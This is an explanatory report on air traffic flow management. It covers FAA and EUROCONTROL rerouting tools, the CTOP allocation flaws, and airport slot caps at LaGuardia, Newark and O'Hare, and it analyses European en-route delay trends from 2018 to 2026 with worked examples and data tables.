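Airlines sometimes kept flights with long delays in a program, which the designers might not have expected. NEXTOR (2018), a research group of American universities, found that flights that stayed in a program had first been assigned an average delay of 65 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for flights that routed out of it. The researchers suspect that airlines with long delays were gambling that other flights would leave and free earlier slots. The average delay of the flights that stayed did fall to 33 minutes, but the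 final delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 51 minutes. Some of these flights may also have stayed because they had no good alternative route, and the researchers called their sample imperfect.

### Playbook routes and severe weather plans

The FAA keeps a National Playbook of prepared routes around commonly blocked areas, which the Command Center can put into use for a whole flow of traffic. If every airline worked out its own detour instead, controllers would face traffic on unfamiliar routes just when storms had made their work harder. Coded departure routes are prepared alternatives between a pair of airports. Each has a short code, so a controller can change a flight's route without reading out every point on it. An FAA lecture from 2006 lists further measures for a constrained area, such as keeping flights below the affected altitudes or "tunneling" them through designated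 corridors.

A severe weather avoidance plan sets out how a centre will handle a day of storms. Its advisories tell airlines which alternative routes they can file and which need coordination first. On a summer shift, dispatchers, who plan and follow an airline's flights, have to read many of these advisories for every flight they handle. Williams and Vital (2025), in *Flow Evaluation Team Yearly Review*, describe this as cumbersome when several storm systems are active. Their team of FAA and airline specialists examined statements from ten centres to see whether software could read them. It found that the statements had much in common but differed significantly in how they described the available routes.

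A compulsory route can also apply to flights that would never have met the storm. The Command Center's en-route staff therefore prefer reroutes tied to a flow constrained area, according to *SWAP 2025 Briefing* (Meyer and Shuler, 2025). These reroutes apply only to flights that would enter the area while the restriction is in force. A dispatcher can avoid one by having the flight leave slightly earlier or later, changing its cruising speed or filing a different route around the area. In Meyer and Shuler's example of a security restriction around Bedminster, New Jersey, flights from Philadelphia to Europe could ignore the published route if they stayed south of the area.

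### Letting airlines rank their routes

An airspace flow program assigns a flight a delay and leaves the airline to look for a way around the area afterwards. The collaborative trajectory options program (CTOP), which the FAA added to its flow management software in 2014, collects alternative routes before assigning delays. An airline can submit several routes for each flight and rate how undesirable each one is in minutes of ground delay. According to the FAA circular that describes the program, *AC 90-115* (2014), managers can set up several constrained areas, each with its own capacity, so they can also limit traffic on the routes around a blocked area. The software then either routes a flight around all the constrained areas or gives it a route through and a departure time.

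Estes and Ball (2019) give an example in *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*. A route around the storm takes 10 minutes longer than the direct route, and the airline counts a minute in the air as two on the ground, so it rates the longer route as equal to 20 minutes of ground delay. The software takes flights in the order in which they were due to reach the first constrained area. It adds each route's rating to its ground delay and assigns the route with the lowest total. The flight waits for the direct route if the delay is 15 minutes, but goes around the storm if it is 30. If the longer route also meets a constrained area with a 12-minute delay, its total is 32, so the flight waits the 30 minutes for the direct route.

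Airlines and the FAA have made little use of the program. Estes and Ball attribute this partly to its flexibility and complexity, which create a lot of work for both sides, and partly to the lack of a clear case for its benefits in particular situations. By April 2025, Williams and Vital's team had only just finished its requirements for the software airlines would use to generate their lists of routes, and the matching FAA training was still in development.

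Estes and Ball also found two flaws in the way the software chooses. The first is that it considers the time each flight would lose but not the time lost by the flights behind it. Suppose 30 flights an hour are due at an area that can take 20, and each has an alternative route that takes 20 minutes longer. The direct route is quicker for the first flights, so they all wait, and the queue grows until the twentieth flight faces a 20-minute delay. From then on, ten flights an hour go round and 20 wait for 20 minutes, so each hour's flights lose 600 minutes in total. If the software had sent every third flight round from the start, the others would have had no delay, and the total would have been 200 minutes. But the first flights to go round would have given up a direct route with almost no delay for the benefit of others.

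The second flaw is that an airline can gain by hiding an alternative route. Suppose an airline's first flight is due at the area at 15:00 and would get a slot at 15:25. Its second flight is due at 15:10, has no good route around the area and would get a slot at 15:40. Other airlines' flights have the four slots in between, which are three minutes apart.

| | First flight | Second flight crosses at | Second flight's delay (minutes) |
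|---|---|---|---|
| Airline declares the alternative | Software sends it round | 15:37 | 27 |
| Airline hides the alternative | Airline sends it round after swapping slots | 15:25 | 15 |

If the airline declares the first flight's alternative, it loses the 15:25 slot and every flight behind moves up one slot. If it hides the alternative, it can give the 15:25 slot to the second flight and then reroute the first flight itself. The second flight gains 12 minutes, and the four flights in between lose the 3 minutes they would each have gained. Estes and Ball found in simulations that revised rules would reduce the cost of delay and encourage airlines to declare more routes. They studied one constrained area with a single way round it, which is simpler than the situations the FAA designed the program for.

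### Rerouting and level capping in Europe

European managers use scenarios, which are prepared sets of changes to the routes or heights of particular traffic flows. A rerouting scenario sends flights between certain cities around a crowded centre. A level-capping scenario keeps flights below a given height so they pass under a busy upper sector. A flight capped at 34,000 feet instead of 36,000 avoids the delay in the upper sector, but it usually burns more fuel and adds one aircraft to the sector below.

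Rerouting a flight is harmless only if the sector it enters has room. Suppose a sector can take 40 entries an hour and 34 are forecast. Twelve more flights have to avoid a storm in an adjacent sector, and each airline's dispatcher sees six free places. If all twelve file through the sector, it will have 46 entries. A central planner can route six of them through it and find another solution for the rest.

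The Network Manager has two tools for checking this in advance. Pierre describes PREDICT, which compares forecast traffic with capacity for up to six days ahead and lets staff try out a measure before they apply it to live traffic. SIMEX, a simulation tool, can also test measures on the day itself. Both depend on knowing which routes airlines will file, so a check can go out of date within hours if those routes change. TUI, a holiday airline, told EUROCONTROL's workshop that its software starts calculating a flight's route 12 hours before departure and optimises it again 9, 6 and 3 hours before. It may keep TUI's flights out of sectors with high forecast delays, but TUI warned that such planning, without coordination across the network, can bunch flights in other sectors.

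### How diverted flights spread the delay

EUROCONTROL reconstructed the storms of 21 July 2024 in three-hour steps. In the morning, Serbia and Hungary reduced their capacities and delays grew across the Balkans. Airlines filed new routes out of the area, which reduced the delays there by early afternoon. But flights that nobody had planned for began to enter sectors elsewhere, notably in Hungary. They also reached the Karlsruhe centre, which handles high-level traffic over much of Germany, while there were storms over the Alps, and delays there rose sharply. One of the possible extra flights in its Alpine sector was from Istanbul to Basel.

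Such flights do harm out of proportion to their number. Björn Lommer of DFS, the German provider, explained that in a storm the controller can no longer plan how to resolve conflicts in advance and has to react to pilots' requests to turn. Unplanned traffic then adds coordination work and makes the regulations already in place less effective, because they were based on a forecast that did not include it. Opening more sectors would help, but Adrian Florea, operations director of the Romanian provider, told CANSO that airspace is hard to rearrange quickly when shifted flows fill a sector.

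When forecasters predict storms, Vienna's centre first cuts capacity by 20% to leave room for unexpected traffic, both in the affected sectors and in those where it expects diverted flights. If a sector is still too full, the centre starts a regulation about four hours ahead and adjusts the rate as the weather becomes clearer. For a sector that normally takes 50 entries an hour, the cut reduces capacity to 40. If the diverted flights do not come and managers are slow to raise the rate, up to ten places an hour go unused.

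The Network Manager's answer is to decide on the detours centrally and earlier. At the March 2025 workshop, it presented scenarios based on the bad-weather patterns of summer 2024. Each scenario moves a limited number of flights to avoid overloading the sectors that receive them. Providers and airlines discuss and approve the scenarios first. The operations centre, advised by meteorologists, can then put them into effect directly when the weather meets agreed triggers. The Network Manager also planned to review each week which provider the resulting delay should count against. Under the existing weather procedure, concerns about performance had delayed decisions.

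Central planning still depends on the forecast. On 21 July 2024 the Marseille centre had 26 regulations that each caused more than 250 minutes of delay, and its flow managers had planned none of them the day before.

### Estimating the minutes saved

EUROCONTROL (2026) made capacity and weather-based operations a priority for summer 2026 and has applied revised procedures since the beginning of May. EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026) credits these procedures with saving 1.22 million minutes of en-route delay by 12 July. The weekly reports allow a comparison of the claimed saving with the delay that remained. The recorded delay below is the average per flight multiplied by the number of flights.

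| Week in 2026 | Saving claimed for the week (minutes) | En-route delay recorded (minutes) | Saving as a share of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 June | 270,000 | 757,000 | 26% |
| 29 June–5 July | 250,000 | 689,000 | 27% |
| 6–12 July | 170,000 | 535,000 | 24% |

By this count, the procedures removed about a quarter of the delay that flights would otherwise have had. For comparison, EUROCONTROL (2026) reported that direct actions by its operations centre cut en-route delay by 9.5% in February, when daily traffic was about 28% lower than in early July.

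By 5 July, the procedures had saved 1.05 million minutes of delay by changing just over 4,100 flights, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026). That is about 256 minutes per changed flight, far more than most of these flights could have been delayed, so most of the saving must come from flights behind them in the queue. If slots are two minutes apart, about 128 later flights would each have to move up one slot to save 256 minutes, which would require more than four hours of continuous queue. A saving that large is possible on a bad day, especially if the changed flight would have crossed several restricted sectors, but it is high for an average.

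EUROCONTROL's briefings do not explain how it made the estimate. The natural method is to simulate the day again with the moved flights on their original routes and compare the total delay. The simulation has to return all the moved flights to their original routes at once, because adding up separate estimates for each flight can overstate the delay saved. For example, if five flights leave the queue ahead of a flight with a 6-minute delay, that flight saves 6 minutes, but adding five separate estimates of 2 minutes would give 10.

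Even a careful simulation needs an assumption about what airlines would have done without the scenario. Some would have rerouted on their own, as they did in the Balkans in 2024. Delays also shrink during the day as other flights cancel or leave. In the American programs that NEXTOR studied, the average delay of the remaining flights fell by about half between the first assignment and the last, so comparing final delays with first assignments would have shown a large saving without any new procedure. ATFM delay also excludes the extra time in the air. If each of the 4,100 flights flew 15 minutes longer, the detours would have added about 61,500 minutes of flying. That is small compared with the claimed saving, but a minute in the air is more expensive than a minute at the gate.

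Total European delay fell in the same period, but this only weakly supports the estimate, because storms vary from summer to summer and some centres had also opened more sectors.

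## Capping airport schedules months ahead

Rerouting and holding flights on the ground can deal with a shortage of capacity that lasts a few hours, but not with a timetable that is too full every day. Suppose an airport can handle 80 take-offs and landings an hour, and airlines schedule 90 an hour from 07:00 to 22:00. The queue grows by 10 flights an hour and reaches 150 by 22:00, when the last flight in it has to wait almost two hours. A ground delay program can keep the waiting aircraft at their gates, but the airport still handles only 80 flights an hour. If airlines schedule 70 an hour instead, the airport has room for 10 more each hour, and can clear a storm's backlog of 40 flights in four hours.

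In 2026 the FAA considered relying on daily flow measures to cope with an overfull summer timetable at Chicago O'Hare. The agency limited the timetable instead because it decided that daily measures would be unsustainable for a whole season and would leave passengers unsure of their travel plans, according to the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026).

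### Airport slots and the High Density Rule

The usual way to limit a timetable is to require an airport slot for each flight. ACL, a company that allocates slots at Heathrow and other airports, defines an airport slot in its *Guidance on Slot Allocation and Slot Monitoring* (2026) as permission to operate at a given airport on a specific date and time. The slot time is when the aircraft reaches or leaves its gate. Airlines usually get airport slots months ahead, while flow managers assign departure slots on the day of the flight.

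The FAA introduced airport slots in 1968 with the High Density Rule, which limited hourly flights at O'Hare, Washington National and New York's three main airports. At LaGuardia, the rule allowed 68 take-offs and landings an hour from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to Ball (2007). Airlines had 62 of these slots, and the other six were for charter, military and private flights. The FAA meant the rule to expire at the end of 1969 but kept extending it, and in 1973 made it indefinite. The agency lifted the limits at Newark in the early 1970s.

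### LaGuardia in 2000

LaGuardia is seven miles from midtown Manhattan and has water on two sides, so there is little room for another runway. The AIR-21 law, enacted on 5 April 2000, created two kinds of exemption from the airport's slot limits. An airline with few or no slots there could have up to 20 in total. Any airline could also add any number of flights to small cities if it used aircraft with fewer than 71 seats. Airlines received an exemption automatically once they certified that they met the conditions.

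Airlines requested exemptions for more than 600 flights a day. The airport had 1,064 scheduled take-offs and landings a day in April and 1,344 by 1 November, and airlines had published schedules for 51 more to start by January. According to figures from DeCota (2001) of the Port Authority, which runs the airport, the total would have been about 1,672, or 57% more than in April, if airlines had flown everything they requested.

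The Port Authority asked airlines in August to schedule new flights outside the busiest hours, and on 19 September it announced a temporary ban on additional flights. That month LaGuardia had more than 9,000 flight delays, three times as many as a year earlier and 25% of the United States total. The FAA put its share in September 1999 at 12%, although a later FAA notice gives 10% for the previous year. As many as 600 flights were late on a single day of good weather. Some flights waited on the ground longer, on average, than their scheduled time in the air.

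The FAA then limited scheduled flights to 75 an hour, plus six for other traffic, from 31 January 2001. This left room for 159 exemptions a day between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. On 4 December the agency held a lottery to set the order in which airlines would choose them. Newcomers went first and could each take up to four exemptions, even in hours that were already full. Airlines serving small cities had the next two rounds, and then all the airlines took turns until the exemptions were gone.

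Most of the cuts fell on the regional partners of Delta, US Airways, Continental and American. These partners had 233 of the 312 daily exemptions eligible for the lottery. The FAA had first planned to let each regional airline choose separately, but after objections it counted all those flying for the same large airline as one. Airlines that had asked for fewer than 20 slots got what they wanted, according to FlightGlobal. Delta had started 46 daily round trips to 14 small cities and warned that it would have to cancel all but a few. Officials from Knoxville, Tennessee, and Portland, Maine, were among those who objected to losing service.

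A 2001 FAA notice in the Federal Register compares the number of delays of at least 15 minutes at the airport before the exemptions, at their height and after the lottery.

| | April 2000 | October 2000 | April 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots and exemptions per hour | 71 | 104 (peak) | 81 |
| Average flights a day | 1,039 | 1,268 | 1,162 |
| Average delays a day | 104 | 330 | 98 |
| Share of flights delayed | 10.0% | 27.4% | 8.4% |
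| Average length of a delay (minutes) | 44.1 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| Average taxi time before take-off (minutes) | 27.0 | 31.8 | 25.5 |

When an airport is near the limit of its capacity, a few more flights can greatly increase delays. From April to October 2000, traffic rose by 22% and the number of delays more than tripled. From October to the following April, traffic fell by only 8%, but delays fell by 70%. The airport's share of national delays fell from almost 30% in the autumn to 11% in the first three months of the cap.

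The comparison does not adjust for weather, and April may be an easier month than October. But April 2001 also had slightly fewer delays than April 2000, with 12% more flights. In September 2000, LaGuardia averaged 1,163 flights a day, about as many as in April 2001, but it had 351 delays a day, compared with 98 in April 2001. One likely reason for the difference is that the cap applied to each hour and so prevented peaks. In September 2000, airlines had scheduled more than 90 flights in some hours. They were also adding flights throughout that month, so its last days were busier than the average.

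The improvement did not last. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2010), which uses a different measure, reports that the share of LaGuardia's departures that were late fell from 26.1% in 2000 to 11.6% in 2002, when air travel was depressed after the attacks of September 2001. By 2007 it had risen to 24.8%.

### Why no airline held back alone

Suppose one more flight in a busy hour delays each of the next 200 flights by half a minute, or 100 minutes in total. An airline that operates 40 of those flights bears 20 minutes of the delay, and one that operates two bears one minute. Each airline compares its own share of the delay with the profit from the new flight, and its competitors bear the rest.

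A large airline therefore has some reason to limit its own flights, as ACCESS Magazine explains, whereas a driver joining a traffic jam has almost none. But if the large airline gives up a flight, a smaller one can take the space, and Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion* argues that this removes the reason for restraint. At LaGuardia in 2000, any airline with small aircraft could fill a gap. An airline could also lose a slot permanently by not using it enough, until the FAA relaxed that rule in November.

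Airlines might still be better off if they all cut flights. Vaze modelled LaGuardia as a game in which each airline chooses how many flights to operate, given what the others do. In the model, a small reduction in the total number of slots substantially reduced delays and considerably increased airlines' profits.

Competition law makes it risky for airlines to agree on such a cut among themselves. In 2003 Congress gave the FAA the power to call meetings at which airlines discuss reducing their schedules. American and United agreed early in 2004 to cut their flights at O'Hare by 5% during certain hours, but this did not end the congestion. The FAA called a meeting that summer and ordered a further 2.5% cut. It also had to stop smaller airlines from adding flights to replace those that had been cut.

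### Historic rights, lotteries, auctions and prices

Once a regulator has set a limit, it has to decide which airlines get the slots. The most common method is historic rights, which let an airline keep the slots it used in the previous year. Under the High Density Rule, an airline lost any slot it used less than 80% of the time, according to the Reason Foundation, and from 1985 airlines could trade slots. Historic rights let airlines invest in gates and plan routes without fear of losing access, but they also protect existing airlines from competition. In a 2001 notice, the FAA described newcomers as facing a "virtual denial of new access" under the trading rules.

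Historic rights can also waste runway capacity, because an airline may fly a small aircraft just to keep a slot. NEXTOR (2019) concluded that past slot rules had encouraged the use of smaller aircraft. At LaGuardia, the share of airline flights on aircraft with fewer than 77 seats rose from 26.5% in April 1996 to 36.7% in April 2001. Part of the rise in the final year of that period came from AIR-21, which reserved one kind of exemption for small aircraft.

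A lottery is quick and gives newcomers a chance. The FAA held the LaGuardia lottery less than four weeks after announcing it. But a lottery assigns times without regard to what a flight is worth to passengers or whether the winner will operate it. Southeast Airlines chose four slot times and never used them. The law barred airlines from selling their exemptions, so no other airline could buy the unused times.

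In an auction, the regulator fixes the number of flights and airlines' bids determine the price. NEXTOR sees close control over delays as the main advantage of auctions. Auctions should also allocate slots to the airlines that can earn the most from them. In 2001 the Port Authority outlined an auction for some of LaGuardia's capacity, after setting aside flights for small cities and a basic allocation for every airline. It expected bids of $20,000 to $30,000 a month for each slot. Many airlines would be paying for access they already had, and a rich airline might outbid a newcomer to keep it out. Cohen, Coughlin and Ott (2009) noted that auctions would be new to airports, although governments had used them for radio frequencies and pollution rights.

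Under congestion pricing, the airport sets a fee instead of a cap, and airlines decide how many flights are worth it. NEXTOR argues that this leaves airlines more freedom over their schedules. One Port Authority proposal was a fee of $350 to $700 for each landing or take-off. A $700 fee comes to $14 a seat on a 50-seat aircraft and less than $5 a seat on a 150-seat one, so airlines would have reason to use larger aircraft. The fee would hurt flights to small cities most, and the Port Authority considered exempting some of them.

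A congestion fee is hard to set, because a fee that is too low leaves the airport congested and one that is too high leaves runway time unused. Charging every airline the same fee also overcharges a large airline, which already bears part of the delay it causes. Either an auction or a congestion fee could raise far more than the airport's costs, and the FAA warned that federal law and international agreements might not allow such charges.

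### Newark and the 2025 shutdown

In 2025, the FAA capped flights at several airports because of controller shortages and equipment failures. On 20 May the FAA (2025) limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and 34 of each at other times, citing the construction, a shortage of controllers and recent equipment problems. According to CAPA's *US FAA extends flight limits at New York City airports*, the FAA also took measures to improve staffing at the Philadelphia facility whose controllers handle Newark's traffic.

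The FAA raised the limit from 68 to 72 flights an hour on 26 October 2025 and extended it for a year, according to its *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025). The travel site DeepArrival reports that the FAA extended the 72-flight limit again, to 30 October 2027, because of the continuing controller shortage. More than a year after the first order, staffing had improved enough to allow only four more flights an hour.

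The government shutdown that autumn led to a much broader cap. Controllers were working without pay, and more and more facilities were reporting staff shortages. The FAA ordered airlines to cut their domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 airports. AAAE's *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* (2025) lists the planned cuts as 4% on 7 November, 6% by the 11th, 8% by the 13th and 10% by the 14th.

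The cuts never reached 10%. According to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025), staffing began returning to normal, so the agency held the reduction at 6% on 12 November and lowered it to 3% two days later. It ended the order on 17 November. The cuts reduced controllers' traffic while staff were short, but the recovery in staffing is not evidence that they worked. The shutdown also ended on 12 November, and the return of pay is a more likely reason that staff came back.

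### O'Hare in 2026

Airlines planned up to 3,080 flights a day at O'Hare for summer 2026, 15% more than the previous summer's peak of about 2,680. In 2025, only 56% of departures and 58% of arrivals had run without delay, and much of the construction that had closed taxiways was due to continue. The FAA also blamed the rivalry between United and American, which were both expanding there.

The FAA first proposed a limit of 2,800 flights a day, then 2,608. It settled on 2,708 after the city's aviation department gave evidence that construction would be less disruptive than in 2025. The FAA aimed only to keep delays no worse than the previous summer's. Each half-hour had its own limit, from 30 flights to 84. The quieter half-hours gave the airport time to recover from delays and let controllers change which runways they were using.

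The FAA divided the flights according to each airline's share of the approved summer 2025 schedule. United objected that this ignored later changes in gate allocation. The FAA replied that basing cuts on the schedules airlines had just filed would give them reason to file unrealistic ones next time. Any limit based on requests creates the same problem, because whoever requests more keeps more after the cuts.

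The cap was due to start on 17 May, but the FAA (2026) moved the date to 2 June because airlines had already assigned crews. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA extends flight cuts at Chicago O'Hare for another year* that by 10 July O'Hare had still suffered significant delays from runway construction and bad weather. Nobody can observe how bad the delays would have been with 3,080 flights. The airport also set a summer passenger record, according to CBS News' *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record* (2026), so the cap did not stop passenger numbers from growing.

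The FAA had expected to drop the cap in October 2026 but extended it for a year. Both large airlines welcomed the decision, which would make sense if each had been adding flights mainly to keep up with the other. Illinois's senators, Durbin and Duckworth (2026), objected to the length of the extension. The High Density Rule also began as a temporary measure, and United has warned that caps could last until 2034.

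New flight restrictions and runway construction reduced capacity at San Francisco from April 2026. Delays rose by 60% in the spring, and in June one in three flights arrived late (Cudahy, 2026, *1 in 3 SFO flights arrived late in June*).

### Seasonal declarations in Europe

European airports with a lasting shortage of capacity set limits before each summer and winter season. The international guidelines distinguish two kinds of congested airport. At a Level 2 airport such as O'Hare, airlines adjust their schedules voluntarily in talks with a facilitator. At a Level 3 (coordinated) airport, an airline needs a slot for every flight, except in emergencies and a few other cases.

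EU law requires each state to ensure that capacity figures are set twice a year for its coordinated airports. These figures must reflect technical, operational and environmental limits, so terminals, aircraft stands or noise rules may limit the number of flights, as well as runways. A coordinator independent of the airlines then allocates slots within these figures, mainly by historic rights. ACL publishes the capacity declarations for the airports it serves. Airlines that repeatedly and intentionally misuse slots at British airports can be fined.

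Setting a seasonal limit involves the same trade-off as setting the rate of a ground delay program, because a low limit wastes capacity on clear days and a high one causes delays in fog. The FAA chose LaGuardia's limit of 75 for good weather and relied on ground delay programs when the weather was worse.

Airport slots limit traffic only at the departure and arrival airports. Nobody allocates slots months ahead for the en-route sectors in between, so flights with valid airport slots can still exceed a sector's declared capacity.

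## European summer delays from 2018 to 2026

Without such a seasonal cap, a lasting shortage of en-route capacity turns into ATFM delay, mostly in summer. July and August 2024 had 38.3% of that year's delay but less than 20% of its flights, according to AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions*. These are the annual figures for en-route delay alone:

| Year | Flights (millions) | En-route delay (million minutes) | Minutes per flight |
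|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 0.88 |
| 2018 | 11.0 | 19.1 | 1.73 |
| 2019 | about 11 | 17.2 | 1.57 |
| 2020–2022 | pandemic and recovery | – | – |
| 2023 | 10.2 | 18.5 | 1.81 |
| 2024 | 10.7 | 22.7 | 2.07 |
| 2025 | 11.1 | about 19 | 1.7 |

EUROCONTROL's figures are not always consistent. Its totals for 2024 work out at 2.12 minutes of delay per flight instead of 2.07, and its *Performance Review Report 2024* gives 2.13.

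Summer averages are much higher. The totals below cover June to August and include delay at airports:

| Summer | Flights a day | Total ATFM delay (million minutes) | Total per flight (minutes) | En-route part (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32,495 | 11.5 | 3.8 | – |
| 2024 | 34,042 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 35,122 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 2026 | 35,959 | about 10.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Summer 2026 had 11% more flights than summer 2023 but slightly less total delay. According to EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025), the en-route delay figure for summer 2025 equalled that of summer 2019, so 2026 was also better than 2019, the last summer before the pandemic.

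### Why delay doubled in 2018

Traffic grew by 3.8% in 2018, as forecasters had expected, but en-route delay doubled. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report 2018* (2019) counts 1.3 million flights delayed by regulations, 55% more than in 2017. Providers attributed 38% of the en-route delay to air traffic control capacity, 25% to weather and 23% to staffing. Strikes caused 7.7%, including the delay in neighbouring centres that took the diverted traffic.

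Six centres produced 60% of the en-route delay. The table shows changes from 2017 to 2018, and its traffic figures cover May to October.

| Centre | En-route delay a day (minutes) | Change in summer traffic | Planned change in capacity | Actual change in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 11,077 | −2.1% | −1% | −11% |
| Marseille | 7,882 | +2.3% | +15% | −5% |
| Maastricht | 4,063 | +0.3% | +2% | 0% |
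| Reims | 3,461 | +3.5% | +5% | −5% |
| Brest | 2,819 | +1.8% | +14% | 0% |
| Vienna | 2,209 | +7.0% | +4% | +1% |

All six centres delivered less capacity than they had planned, and only Vienna had traffic growth well above the network's average.

Marseille had 19 days of strikes by the end of June. It opened only 10 sectors on those days, compared with up to 27 on the same days of the week later in the summer, and some of its traffic moved to Reims. But Marseille's delay got worse after the strikes ended, reaching 5.2 minutes per flight in July. In August, staffing accounted for 57% of the delay there, according to FABEC, a group of six countries that coordinate their airspace.

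In a EUROCONTROL article, Razvan Bucuroiu, the Network Manager's head of network strategy, named staffing as the main reason for the year's delays. He accepted that the weather had been bad, but thought it would have caused much less disruption if centres had not already been short of capacity. This is plausible, because a centre with spare controllers can open extra sectors for traffic diverted around a storm.

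### How Karlsruhe ran out of sectors

A shortage of controllers at the Karlsruhe centre led to restrictions on flights in summer 2018. In the main hours, the centre opened five or six fewer sectors than a year earlier, or about 20% fewer. Its capacity fell by only 11%, perhaps because it merged its quieter sectors first.

Suppose two neighbouring sectors can each handle 40 flights an hour and 33 are due in each, so neither needs a regulation. If only one team of controllers is available, the centre has to merge the sectors, and the merged sector might handle only 50 flights an hour. Even if 6 flights cross both sectors and are now counted once, 60 are due, and flow managers have to hold back 10.

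Karlsruhe's regulations fit this pattern. Providers call a sector elementary if they cannot divide it further. Almost half of Karlsruhe's regulations applied to elementary sectors in 2016, the last year in which it had no staffing problems, but only a quarter did in 2017 and 2018. The other three-quarters limited traffic in merged sectors, which the centre could in principle have split with enough controllers. At Maastricht, the share on elementary sectors fell from 61% to 41% in one year.

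Karlsruhe's en-route delay doubled to 3.18 minutes per flight between May and October. The Network Manager and several centres had prepared for the shortage by diverting flights to other routes and altitudes, which reduced Karlsruhe's traffic. The remaining traffic was still too much for the sectors Karlsruhe could open.

Over the year, Karlsruhe attributed 1.10 minutes of delay per flight to capacity and 0.43 to staffing. Because it had announced its staff shortage in advance, much of the resulting delay would have counted as capacity delay. The 23% recorded under staffing across Europe is too low for the same reason.

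The large number of regulations, more than 400 across the network on some days in 2018, also made traffic harder to predict. Each time flow managers adjusted a regulation, some flights received new take-off times and reached other sectors earlier or later than planned, which led managers there to adjust their own regulations. That summer, the forecast for a regulated sector was still wrong by an average of 5.1 flights when the hour began.

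### Why the shortage lasted

Providers cut recruitment after the 2008 downturn, probably because they expected less traffic and wanted to reduce costs. This did little visible harm at first. Europe had about 26,100 flights a day in 2009 and 26,200 in 2013, when en-route delay was only 0.53 minutes per flight. By 2018, traffic had grown by 15% and delay per flight had more than tripled. Providers had begun recruiting more controllers in 2014, but too late to prevent the rise in delay.

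Training a controller takes two years on average, according to the Performance Review Body's *PRB Monitoring Report 2018* (2019), so a centre that needed more controllers in 2018 had to start training them by 2016. The body, which advises the European Commission, found that nobody had foreseen Karlsruhe's shortage of controllers in time. Germany had spent less than planned on staff since 2015, although the problem had been known since 2016.

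Suppose a centre loses 15 controllers a year and is already 30 short when it starts training 30 a year. Another 30 leave before the first class qualifies two years later, so the centre is still 30 short after that class joins. Each later class replaces the year's 15 leavers and fills 15 vacancies. The centre is fully staffed four years after training starts, provided every trainee passes and traffic does not grow.

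Qualified controllers are also hard to move between centres. IATA, the airlines' trade association, noted that Germany's provider had been unable to move enough staff from Munich to Karlsruhe.

The shortage was also concentrated in a few places. The Performance Review Body attributed 69% of the delay in 2018 to eight of more than 50 centres. It pointed out that other centres, including some with comparable traffic and complexity, had coped.

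### Moving flights in 2019

Network capacity was even lower at the start of 2019. EUROCONTROL's *All together now! Coping with air traffic this summer* warned of 30 to 35 million minutes of ATFM delay that year, including delay at airports, compared with 25.6 million in 2018. Large-scale recruitment could not help in time, so the Network Manager agreed with providers and airlines to move more than 1,000 flights a day away from congested areas by rerouting them or keeping them at lower levels. It also asked controllers to avoid giving aircraft shortcuts, because a flight that arrives early can overload the next sector.

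The detours added 1.62 nautical miles and 10.55 kg of fuel to the average European flight that summer compared with 2017, according to early data that the Network Manager gave the Performance Review Body. That is less than 0.2% of the fuel an average flight burns, but most flights did not change their route or level. If 1,000 of about 35,000 daily flights accounted for the whole increase, each would have flown about 57 nautical miles farther and burned about 370 kg more fuel. The smaller set of detours in 2018 had added 0.03 nautical miles and 0.19 kg to the average flight.

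En-route delay fell by 9% in 2019, according to *Operational En-route ANS Performance*, a chapter of a EUROCONTROL performance review. Most of the improvement came from better weather. Delay attributed to capacity and staffing rose slightly, from about 11.5 to 11.7 million minutes. The airline group A4E agreed that the measures had worked but added that traffic had grown by only 0.9% instead of the predicted 3% and that there had been fewer strikes. The measures may have prevented a larger rise in capacity and staffing delay, since centres had less capacity than the year before, but they did not reduce the underlying shortage.

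### The pandemic and the return of delay

The pandemic cut European traffic by more than half in 2020, which removed most of the pressure on sectors. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) reports 1.7 minutes of en-route delay per flight in 2025, less than in any of the previous three years. Delay was therefore back at about its 2018 level by 2022, three years before the number of flights returned to its 2019 level.

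In 2024, en-route delay was 19% higher than in 2018, with 3% fewer flights, partly because traffic had moved. Ukraine's airspace has been closed since February 2022, and airlines have avoided parts of the Middle East, so more flights pass through south-eastern Europe. EUROCONTROL reported that some parts of the network had 20 to 30% more traffic than in 2019, even though the total was lower. Centres in northern Europe with spare controllers cannot use them to open sectors over Hungary.

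Budapest's delay tripled in 2024 because of storms, staffing problems and sectors that were already full. Delay also tripled at Zagreb, where traffic grew by 12.8%, more than forecast. Karlsruhe, Marseille and Reims all did better than in 2023. Armed forces also asked for more airspace for training, which left less room for civil flights.

### What improved in 2025 and 2026

En-route delay per flight fell by 21% in 2025, although traffic grew by 4%. Weather delay fell by 38%, and delay from capacity and staffing by 12%. Since weather had caused more than a third of the delay in 2024, the drop in weather delay accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

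Much of the fall in delay in 2025 was luck with the weather. Weather caused more than half of the day's en-route delay on 43 days in 2024 and on 23 days in 2025. Weather delay, including delay at airports, was about 2.4 million minutes lower in summer 2025 than the summer before. EUROCONTROL estimates that its new weather procedures saved at least 720,000 minutes that summer, so milder weather probably helped more than the procedures.

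Providers can take more credit for the fall in capacity and staffing delay. CANSO's *Summer 2025* (2025) attributes the better summer partly to improved rosters and better planning of when to open sectors. Over the year, capacity and staffing delay fell by 87% in Hungary, 78% in Croatia and 29% in Germany, but rose by 67% in France.

Summer 2026 set a traffic record, with 2.4% more flights a day than in 2025, while total ATFM delay per flight fell by 17%. Fink (2026), in *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*, reports that EUROCONTROL attributed 49% of en-route delay to capacity and staffing, 43% to storms and 1% to strikes. Regulations still delayed 21% of all flights.

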